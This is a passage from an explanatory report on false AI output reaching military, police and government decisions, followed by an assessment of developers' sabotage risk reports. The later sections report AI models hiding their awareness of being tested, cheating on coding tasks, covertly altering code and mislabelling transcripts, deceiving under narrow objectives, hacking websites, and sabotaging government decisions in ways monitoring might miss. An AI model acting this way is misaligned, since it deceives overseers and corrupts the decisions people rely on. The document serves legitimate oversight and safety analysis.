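The missing detail about the cargo is a bigger problem, because without it the kind of error is unclear. The chatbot may have invented something that appeared nowhere in the intelligence, or it may have misread an ambiguous entry. Some industrial parts have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a human analyst could have made the second mistake too. One source called the report "entirely false", which suggests something worse than a borderline misreading, but nobody has explained publicly how officials established the truth without boarding the ship. If they reread the manifest and found nothing to support the chatbot's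 answer, they showed that the report was baseless, but not what was in the hold. That was probably enough in practice, because so few ships carry nuclear components that the claim needed strong evidence, as the base-rate calculation for the imaginary navy showed.

### How strong the evidence is

The whole account comes from four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that neither Special Operations Command Pacific nor the Pentagon responded to CNN's requests for comment, and that Central Command, whose area includes the Middle East, did not immediately respond. The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed or denied the story since. Newspapers in several countries repeated the story, but they all relied on CNN, so their reports don't make it more credible.

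The main official reaction has come from three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They wrote to Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, asking them to give inspectors general (the government's internal watchdogs) unrestricted access to investigate both the ship and the school. Their letter cites public reports and refers only to a "potential" hallucination, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, so it doesn't confirm CNN's account. As senior members of committees that deal with intelligence and defence, the three may know more than they can say.

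The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single source and is harder to assess than the claim that the United States came close to boarding the ship. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that too little evidence is public to say whether the operation would have led to a clash. According to The Maritime Executive, it would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. A boarding party would soon have found that the report was wrong, but by then the crew might have resisted, or China might have responded in a way that the United States felt obliged to answer.

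### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which draws on interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports at least 168 deaths. In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

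The false premise was that the site belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful of Iran's armed forces. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Guard compound, but satellite images show that by 2017 it had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. The school also had a website.

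American records still listed the school as a Guard facility. The military entered it, along with other potential targets, into Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan and coordinate operations. The school became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

### Competing explanations

People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates using old information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Hardly anyone disputes that the intelligence was out of date, but people disagree about why nobody corrected it in time and how much AI is to blame.

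One explanation is that an analyst's warning never reached the main targeting database. The analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to it. Anyone who looked up the site in the main database would have seen the old classification without the analyst's note.

CNN has reported a more troubling account, in which commanders ignored a warning that the intelligence was badly outdated, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026). Both accounts could be true if there was more than one warning, but they point to different remedies. Connecting the two databases would have helped if the note never reached the planners, but might have changed nothing if commanders read a warning and went ahead anyway.

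Officials in the Pentagon inquiry also blamed over-reliance on AI. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this. The expectation resembles the failure that Barrett and colleagues describe, in which a person believes an automated system has abilities it lacks.

Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, but said that users of such tools often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them.

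Palantir and the officials could both be right, because software can work as its maker intended while its users skip a check they think it does for them. Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work. This suggests that Maven didn't previously do what some users assumed it did.

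Other people reject the focus on AI. In March, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who blamed humans, pointing to stale data that people had compiled and fed to Maven. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that even in 2017 it was hard to find people to do it.

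Staff cuts may have removed another chance to catch the error. Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian deaths, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from such a unit reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve the group. Such reviews had been routine in recent years, though not mandatory. It is unclear whether a reviewer would have questioned this site.

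The Pentagon's full investigation began in March, and officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress in May that he was committed to transparency, but EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported on 23 October that the inquiry was still unpublished. Until the Pentagon publishes it, the public has only the details that officials chose to give reporters. Some of those officials may have reasons to blame one party rather than another, and Palantir has a commercial reason to blame the data.

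### Stale data and speed

No published account says that an AI invented anything about the school. People created the record, and it was correct at the time. If Maven later presented the site as a Guard facility, it was accurately repeating an outdated record, so a test for hallucinations would not have caught the error.

Military Times also cites Defense Department data showing that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. That low accuracy probably had little to do with this strike. The school seems to have become a target because a database listed it, not because software misidentified the building in a photograph.

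AI more likely contributed through its speed and the trust that some staff placed in the system. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In past conflicts, staff needed hours to prepare lists of proposed targets. Before the attack on Iran, Maven did much of that work in several minutes.

A faster process can do more harm even if it makes no more mistakes per target. Suppose, for illustration, that one record in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as a military site. A force that hit 20 targets a day would strike one such building every 50 days on average, and after the first it could stop and check its records for similar errors. A force that hit 1,000 targets in a day would, on average, strike one on the first day, before it had any earlier mistake to learn from.

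Checking was still possible at that speed. If looking at a recent satellite image took five minutes per target, checking 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours, or a day's work for ten or eleven people. Finding people with the right skills might have been harder than finding the hours, given what Shanahan said about the state of the profession. But Maven had saved much staff time, and the military could have used some of it for these checks. The decision to attack on that schedule caused the hurry at least as much as the software did.

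The role of language models is less clear. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for strikes. Lyngaas, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, cites several sources who said that tools such as Claude flagged potential targets for commanders. But in the first days of the war, CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* noted that the Pentagon had not said exactly how it was using the model.

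No public evidence shows that Claude drafted a justification for striking the school. If it did, a years-old database entry would have reached commanders as new, fluent legal reasoning, and Minab would look more like the ship case, in which AI made a false claim seem more authoritative. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, points out that the reporting also doesn't establish that an AI system decided on the strike by itself. Cooper has said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack.

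### Why the military stopped one operation and not the other

| | Chinese ship | School in Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Where the falsehood arose | In a chatbot's answer | In a record that had been true years earlier |
| What AI did | Made the false claim, then formatted it as a report | Processed the record and recommended the target |
| Decisions at the time | One unusual operation | More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
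| Time to check | Unknown, but long enough for the report to circulate and aircraft to take off | Years to correct the record, but little time once planning began |
| Who could have checked | The analyst, other intelligence staff, officials planning the boarding | Intelligence analysts, targeting staff, civilian-harm specialists, commanders |
| What would have exposed the error | Reading the underlying intelligence | A recent satellite image or the school's website |
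| Result | Cancelled before anyone boarded | More than 150 people killed |

The ship was not boarded because officials reviewed the original data while they could still cancel the operation. According to Perfil, they found inconsistencies in the identification of the cargo. Their reason for reviewing the data isn't public, but officials are likely to double-check an operation like this one, because boarding a ship from a nuclear-armed country is rare and politically dangerous, and the claim about its cargo was new. The school, by contrast, was one entry in a very long list, and its classification had been in the records for years.

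The type of error also mattered. The chatbot's mistake was in the report but not in the original intelligence, so anyone who compared the two could find it. At Minab, the mistake was in the original record. An officer who had doubts about the school and looked it up in the main database would have found it listed as a Guard facility. The check that saved the ship would therefore have failed at Minab, where finding the mistake required evidence from outside the database.

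In the ship case, nobody caught the error before the report went out, and officials found it only when aircraft were already flying, so the case doesn't show that the military's checks work well. If a routine final review found the error, a similar review would have a fair chance of catching the next one, but if one officer happened to find the claim odd, a different officer might miss the next false report.

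### What one near miss says about frequency

If CNN's sources are right, the ship case shows that a chatbot's error can pass through a real military and set an armed operation in motion. But we can infer very little from it about how often this happens. If such near misses occur independently at a steady average rate, and exactly one occurred in the spring of 2026, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 per spring, or from one near miss every 40 years to five or six each spring.

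Even that wide range is too narrow, because it is based on the assumption that every near miss becomes public. This one took months to emerge, and did so only because people were willing to talk to reporters about secret work. If only one in ten reached the press, the true rate would be ten times higher. Another bias makes the estimate too high, since people are discussing the spring of 2026 only because something happened then.

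The share of false reports that officials catch is just as uncertain. Officials caught the false report in the only case counted here, which is statistically compatible with a success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Counting Minab as a failure wouldn't improve the estimate much, because officials there faced a different kind of error.

There is also no published count of the AI-assisted intelligence reports that reached commanders that spring, so the rate of near misses is unknown. One near miss in 1,000 reports would be an alarming rate of 0.1%, while one in 100,000 would be 0.001%. The tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil are a poor substitute for that count, because most of them probably had nothing to do with intelligence and the analyst may have used some other tool.

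People also make such mistakes without using a chatbot. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. Several veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI puts analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and that younger analysts may trust the tools too readily. These are plausible reasons to expect more errors, but showing that AI has made false intelligence more common would require knowing how often analysts were wrong before they used it.

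There is a little evidence that the ship was not the only case. One of CNN's sources said that similar hallucinations had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies since the tools became common. This mainly concerns the first link of the chain, because the published accounts don't say whether any of those errors reached a commander. The senators have asked the inspectors general to look for undisclosed cases as well. The inspectors general could count the errors that analysts caught, which rarely make the news, and compare them with the number of reports in which AI made no mistake.

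## False AI output in policing, public spending and official reports

Civil cases are easier to reconstruct than the two military ones because inspectors, parliamentary committees and courts have published evidence with dates for several of them.

### A football match that never took place

Supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv were barred from its match against Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. A safety advisory group convened by the city council had decided on 16 October that the visiting club should get no tickets. The group was following a recommendation from West Midlands Police, whose evidence eventually included a reference to a match that never took place.

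Guildford (2026), then the force's chief constable, explained in a letter to MPs how the false match reached the advisory group. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. Copilot's answer, a match against the London club West Ham, was false. The operation's commander received it by email that day and noted it in his plan, and the manager repeated it to senior officers on 17 September. It then went into a written report for the advisory group, dated 23 October.

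Also on 17 September, an independent ethics panel asked the force how it would handle access to Copilot and whether it would train officers. According to The JC, a Jewish newspaper, an assistant chief constable replied that a policy on permitted uses already existed, that training everyone would be very expensive, and that office-based staff would be given the tool.

Following up the claim would easily have shown that the match never took place. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, told MPs on 1 December that West Ham had played the Greek club Olympiacos on the day of the supposed match (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). He said Maccabi's last match in Britain had been against Chelsea, and that he had gone to it. He added that he would have expected the force to ask London's police how the visiting fans had behaved if the West Ham match had been real.

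This also suggests that the invented match had little influence on the decision. The reference to it didn't mention violence, and it wasn't in the briefings before the ban. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) found from recordings that the match first came before the advisory group in the written report, when the group met on 24 October to reconsider the ban. Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, lists seven other inaccuracies in that report, most about disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in 2024. The written report said that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river. Dutch police told the inspectors that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group.

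The Amsterdam claims mattered much more, because the force's view of those events had tipped it towards a ban. Cooke traces only the West Ham match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) cites confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Some of the AI material was in a letter that the force sent to the advisory group on 10 October, six days before the ban. If that is right, false AI output contributed to the original decision, but outsiders can't tell how much without seeing the evidence.

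AI was probably not the main cause. Cooke and the committee both blame confirmation bias, meaning the force too readily accepted information that fitted its view of the fans. At least one error came from people. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had been deployed, but the Dutch police said the number was 1,200 and that they had mentioned 5,000 when discussing a match in Paris. The force also had sound intelligence that some local people were talking about arming themselves, so an accurate report might have led to the same ban.

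Several people could have caught the errors. Some of the report's contents never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match did not help prepare it. The advisory group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it later had to ask for more. The region's elected police commissioner told MPs he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence, then quoted at length from a Dutch report that contradicted it.

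Establishing that AI was involved took longer than showing that the match was false. Guildford told MPs on 1 December that the error came from "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He learned that Copilot had been used on 9 January, four months after the search. The committee accepted that he hadn't meant to mislead it, but found that others in the force knew by 6 January.

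Guildford retired early after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. The police conduct watchdog is investigating allegations that he, three other officers and a staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings (IOPC, 2026). The force says it has since barred AI from similar intelligence work (Police Professional, *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate*, 2026).

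### Contracts marked for cancellation

In February 2025 President Trump gave US government agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. On 17 March Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, began work there for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office then run by Elon Musk. By the next day he had written a program that used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. ProPublica (2025) obtained the code and found that it had flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

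The program read each contract twice, first to extract details such as its total value and then to decide whether it was munchable. Both times the model received only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words. ProPublica found that the program valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands. These wrong values add up to about $37 billion. Sometimes the program had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked up an irrelevant number. The correct values were in a public spending database, and anyone who sorted the program's list by value would have seen the repeated figure.

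The errors of judgement were harder to spot. One contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients. The model recorded every detail as "not found", treated the work as administrative and marked it munchable. ProPublica also found that every clarification made to the instructions to fix past mistakes was a response to the model flagging too few contracts. Correcting only this kind of error would tend to produce more wrong flags.

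It is unclear how many contracts the department cancelled because of the tool. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. But the department began cancelling contracts before the tool existed. Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts* reported a large batch of cancellations a week after Trump's order, and a spokesman said in *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) that ending a contract can take months. Some of the two dozen may therefore have been chosen without the tool.

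Chance could also explain much of the overlap. Democratic staff on a Senate committee counted 655 cancelled contracts, which is 0.9% of 76,000, so 2,000 contracts picked at random would include about 17 of them. Two dozen is not many more, but it is a minimum because reporters had to confirm each cancellation separately, and the real overlap could be much larger. The department could settle the question by publishing a full list, but ProPublica reports that the lists it gave Congress were incomplete and inaccurate.

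Lavingia and the department both say staff reviewed the flagged contracts before anyone cancelled them, and Lavingia says staff corrected the wrong values. If so, the fifth link of the chain broke for that kind of error. But the reviews may not always have been thorough. Before Lavingia arrived, one employee had only a few hours to justify keeping a contract, and an internal email limited such justifications to 255 characters. A reviewer who believed a contract cost $34 million would also have had more reason to cancel it.

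A congressional staffer told Federal News Network that the Department of Veterans Affairs had reinstated some of the canceled contracts, though nothing links those contracts to the AI tool (*VA cuts support work for new EHR after canceling hundreds of contracts*, 2025).

ProPublica published its findings on 6 June, 80 days after Lavingia finished the first version. He had posted a version of the code online in late March, but the code alone didn't show which contracts it had flagged. An insider contacted the reporters and told them, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025). In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), senators then asked the department's inspector general to review the cancellations.

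### Invented references in official documents

Language models invent plausible references for much the same reasons that they invent birthdays, and some of these have ended up in government publications.

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte on a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. Deloitte had charged about A$440,000 for the report. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book that didn't exist. It also cited invented papers and included a made-up quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

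The department said the corrections did not affect the recommendations. That may be true if the consultants had reached their conclusions by other means and then added the references to support them. But in that case the references were never evidence for the conclusions, and readers who took them as evidence were misled even where the conclusions were right.

South Africa's case was more embarrassing because the document was a draft national policy on AI. The government published it for comment in April 2026, and journalists soon found that some of its academic references did not exist. The communications minister withdrew the draft within weeks and said that AI had most likely generated the citations and nobody had checked them.

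ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had a similar problem with its reports on digital threats. German researchers checked the footnotes in one report and found that 26 of the 492 (about 5%) were faulty. Some of the links were dead. The agency acknowledged shortcomings and said it had used AI for minor editing. A dead link is weaker evidence of invention than a citation to a book its supposed author never wrote, because links also break when websites move pages.

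None of the three documents is known to have caused a harmful decision. Institutions passed on the false references, but there is no evidence that anyone acted on them before outsiders objected. The false references mainly damaged the documents' credibility, since a reader who finds one invented source has reason to doubt the others.

### Robodebt and Horizon

The judgment that Deloitte's report misquoted came from a case about Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. It used a simple calculation, not an AI assistant. From 2015, the government divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly between the 26 fortnights of the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits.

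Averaging gives the wrong fortnightly figure for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost the job and truthfully reported no income for the second half. Averaging over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden that amount each fortnight while on benefits.

Officials had previously looked into such discrepancies themselves. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, often with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, the government treated the average as their real income. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that this might be unlawful. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against the method, but the tribunal did not publish such rulings, and the department kept using it without appealing. The government conceded the point in court only in November 2019. It later agreed to repay about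 A$721 million on 470,000 debts.

The British Post Office acted on false output for much longer. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software could make a branch's accounts show a shortfall when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, including a log of known errors.

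Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024, 25 years after Horizon came into use.

In both cases, the people harmed knew from the start that something was wrong, but each could dispute only their own debt or accounts. The Post Office told some subpostmasters that nobody else was having trouble. Some people paid money they didn't owe just to end the matter, and some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to avoid prison. These responses could even seem to confirm the error. An official looking at the totals could take a high repayment rate as proof that the debts were real.

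Both cases show that an institution can go on acting on a false premise for years if it treats a machine's figure as true until a member of the public proves otherwise. A tax office would create the same conditions if it used an AI assistant to calculate what small firms owed and made each firm disprove the result. Neither case shows how often AI assistants are wrong.

### Why some errors surfaced sooner

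| Case | What was false | How it came to light | Time until someone responsible accepted the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands Police | A football match | Newspapers, MPs and an adviser compared the police report with outside records | About three months |
| Veterans Affairs | Contract values | An insider gave reporters the code and results | Under three months (the programmer; the department defended its review) |
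| Deloitte | References and a quotation | An academic recognised a non-existent book | About three months |
| South Africa | References | Journalists looked for the sources | Weeks |
| ENISA | Footnotes | Researchers followed the links | Months |
| Robodebt | Debts | Recipients, campaigners and lawyers fought the scheme | More than four years |
| Horizon | Shortfalls in accounts | Subpostmasters sued together | About 20 years |

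Outsiders found the recent errors quickly because they could read what the institution had relied on. The South African, Deloitte and ENISA documents were public from the start. The police report and the contract list became available only through leaks, and without those leaks the false match and the $34 million contracts might still be unknown. By contrast, the errors in Robodebt and Horizon reached people one at a time, in letters and account statements that nobody else saw.

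For an error to be found, someone also has to want to check. Many people objected to the ban on Maccabi's fans, including MPs and much of the Jewish community, and The JC had obtained official Dutch reports that contradicted the police. Veterans Affairs staff were losing their jobs, and opposition senators were already demanding a list of the cancelled contracts. By contrast, a ministry's routine summary of grain reserves has no obvious opponents who would check it.

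Motivation isn't enough, however, without an outside record to check against. Subpostmasters facing prison had as strong a motive as almost anyone, but they had nothing independent to compare with Horizon's figures. By contrast, football results, contract values and book titles are recorded in places the institution doesn't control. Robodebt fell between these cases, because payslips that could disprove a debt existed, but the person had to find them.

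These explanations fit the cases well, but seven cases are too few to show which factor matters most. Quick and slow discoveries also differ in other ways. Correcting a footnote costs an agency very little, whereas admitting that Robodebt was unlawful cost the Australian government hundreds of millions of dollars, so it had a strong reason to resist. An outside record is useless if nobody consults it, as with the Minab school's website. Officials can sometimes find an error without outsiders by going back to the original material, as they did with the report about the Chinese ship.

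Even the errors that were found quickly were mostly found too late to prevent action. Aston Villa had played Maccabi more than three weeks before MPs heard that the West Ham match was fictitious, and the department had cancelled hundreds of contracts before ProPublica's report appeared. Only the South African draft was withdrawn before it could take effect.

### The cases nobody hears about

These conditions determine which errors become known, so the known cases are a misleading sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials put 1,000 false AI statements into documents in a year, half in published reports and half in internal papers. If outsiders find 20% of the published errors and 1% of the internal ones, they will know of 100 published errors and five internal ones. Published reports would then seem to contain 95% of the errors, although they contain only half. The errors in internal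 papers may also be more dangerous, since those papers include most of the briefings that ministers and commanders act on.

The known cases also exclude any error that takes more than about three years to discover, because officials have had capable AI assistants for only that long. An error that began in 2024 and took as long to emerge as Horizon's would not become known until the 2040s. The recent cases therefore do not show that people usually discover false AI output within a few months.

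People may misidentify the cause of some errors they discover. Until January 2026, the official explanation for the West Ham match was an ordinary internet search, and that explanation might still stand if one interviewee had not told Cooke's inspectors about Copilot. Once people know that a document contains AI errors, they may also wrongly blame AI for its other errors, as someone might have done with the figure of 5,000 Dutch officers.

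All of this could make the problem look smaller than it is, but case reports also leave out the uses that went well. No newspaper would have reported a Copilot search that returned the right football match. No one has published a count of the searches West Midlands Police made, or of the government reports that consultants have drafted with AI and that contain nothing invented. Assistants may also have caught mistakes that officials would have missed, and these successes are even less likely to become public.

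The cases are therefore good evidence of how false output gets through an institution, but not of how often it does. Estimating that rate would require checking a random sample of AI-assisted documents, including internal ones, against their sources.

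## Developers' assessments of the risk in government use

Nobody has published a sample of that kind, so companies that supply assistants to governments have had to judge the risk largely by argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) sets out one such argument in detail. It considers "decision sabotage", in which a model uses its influence over the information reaching important decision-makers to steer government actions towards its own interests. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had already covered the same danger.

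The February report rates the overall risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic thinks most of that risk comes from the use of models inside AI companies, and that governments account for a large majority of the rest. The rating covers actions that could make a global catastrophe much more likely, for example by raising its probability by half. A false grain figure that caused hunger in three provinces would probably fall below that threshold.

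One slanted briefing would rarely be enough for sabotage on this scale. A model would have to choose what to show many decision-makers and advisers, over many conversations, without arousing suspicion. Anthropic rates this as high in frequency and moderate in complexity, and lists three factors that make it unlikely:

| Factor | Anthropic's reasoning | Stated strength |
|---|---|---|
| No consistent tendency | Claude Opus 4.6, the model assessed, has no coherent goals that would lead it to sabotage government decisions | Strong |
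| Cautious adoption | Governments are slow to adopt new technology, and AI does not have a reputation for being highly reliable | Moderate |
| Monitoring | Staff might notice suspicious reasoning or inexplicable recommendations, although Anthropic sees little of how governments use its models | Weak |

Anthropic considers the first factor largely sufficient by itself, because a model without a consistent goal wouldn't slant its advice the same way hundreds of times. Slanting advice often also gives people more chances to notice. For example, if a model needed to slant 200 briefings and each had an independent 1% chance of exposing it, it would escape detection only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). However, an official who found one slanted figure would probably take it for an ordinary mistake, so the real chance of exposure could be much lower.

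The report makes one exception, for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an adversary could plant and that appear only in particular circumstances. Anthropic knows of no successful such attack, but says its limited view of government use makes realistic testing difficult.

### How well tests can rule out a hidden aim

METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined a companion report on Opus 4.6 that covers the same government pathway. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the overall risk is very low, but only "mostly" agrees about governments. It finds a "significant issue" with the reasoning there, METR's term for a problem that adds real uncertainty without changing the report's main conclusion.

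The argument relies on Anthropic's alignment assessment, the tests and audits it uses to look for harmful goals. METR thought these were not sensitive enough, partly because a model may recognise an artificial scenario and behave differently in it. METR was also uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals. On one set of long programming tasks, the model cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR took examples like this as a sign that the assessment could have missed other bad behaviour, though cheating at programming is very different from plotting to influence a government.

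METR's confidence also rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That record is less reassuring about use by governments, because their mistakes are often secret. The false report about the Chinese ship, for example, took months to become public.

METR had access to unpublished material, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. METR says Anthropic's publication check led to only one change, the rewording of a minor point.

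Other tests support METR's concern that models recognise artificial scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Someone reading the transcripts would therefore have missed most of this awareness. In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic also reported significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model did not always verbalise.

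This could make a clean test result much weaker evidence of good behaviour. If a model behaved well in all 1,000 test conversations, we could normally conclude with 95% confidence that it behaves badly in less than about 0.3% of conversations. But if it recognised 800 of them as tests, as Opus 4.6's 80% rate would imply, and those 800 gave no evidence of how it behaves outside tests, the remaining 200 would only support a limit of about 1.5%.

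That calculation is pessimistic, because a model that suspects a test may not behave differently. It might also suspect tests during real work and behave well there for the same reason. But Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models will probably be better at hiding that they suspect a test, which would make the problem harder to measure.

Direct evidence of sabotage is mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of research in four frontier models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling a transcript is a small-scale example of the danger in government use, because someone else will rely on the label.

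Instructions can also give a model an aim it didn't have. When testers told Opus 4.6 to pursue a narrow objective single-mindedly, it appeared more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). A ministry that told its assistant to maximise export revenue at all costs might get similar behaviour.

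None of this shows that a Claude model has a lasting plan of its own, and such a plan still seems unlikely. But Anthropic used only "a few very lightweight assessments" to check how its model would behave in government work, so rating the evidence "strong" seems too generous, even if the conclusion is right.

### How cautious governments have been

The February report predicts that major governments will make substantial use of Opus 4.6, which seems to conflict with its second factor. Both could be true if governments used the model widely for routine work but not for important decisions, so the Pentagon's drive to give AI to three million personnel doesn't by itself refute Anthropic's argument.

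The case of the Chinese ship is stronger evidence against this assessment. An analyst passed a chatbot's answer to commanders in a report, so an assistant can influence an important decision even if no senior official uses it. AI's reputation for unreliability didn't make the commanders more cautious, because they apparently didn't know that AI had helped to write the report.

Some intelligence agencies have also changed how they work. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to a single office that now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Even 2,000 a month would be about 100 per working day. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the surveillance cases Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet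 and Opus models, so governments didn't need the company's most powerful models.

These accounts come from Anthropic's investigation of misuse and contain little information about how carefully officers check the results. They also don't show a cabinet or legislature relying on an assistant, and these are the kinds of bodies that the February report most strongly describes as cautious. But caution now seems to be a weak safeguard in military and intelligence work.

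### What monitoring would catch

Anthropic's low opinion of the third factor seems justified, because even its monitoring of how its own staff use its models has large gaps. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reproduces the company's description of this monitoring as of the summer. Automated monitors focus on sessions in which a model uses tools, for example to run code, and leave out some non-coding work. An extra sample covers 0.02% of all internal traffic. Researchers read about 50 flagged sessions a week.

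This is a reasonable way to look for a model tampering with code, but it is much less suited to checking advice, which may consist only of text. As thezvi points out, a model trying to persuade its user might do so in the steps that the monitors skip.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* says Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of frontier models as agents, but that doesn't show the company what happens inside a ministry. Its investigators did uncover the Chinese surveillance unit, but a request to investigate a religious group is suspicious on its face. A summary that leaves out the three hungriest provinces is harder to notice, because it looks normal to anyone who hasn't read the forty regional reports.

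### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's next full Risk Report, in August 2026, raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept the government pathway, now called "Undermining decisions within major governments". SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models. In one evaluation, according to thezvi, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed this only when it reviewed old records after similar problems at OpenAI.

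The new rating therefore isn't a response to anything that happened in a government. Anthropic said its arguments would probably still support "very low", but it chose "low" because it had become less certain. The labels have no published numerical meaning, so nobody can say how much the estimate rose. thezvi would call the risk "medium" and found the arguments less reassuring than expected.

The August report calculates risk by multiplying the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) goes through the argument claim by claim. Its central claim is that current models probably can't reason, plan and act against their developer's wishes without leaving evidence. If they can, the lack of evidence for hidden aims is a much weaker reason to think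 they have none.

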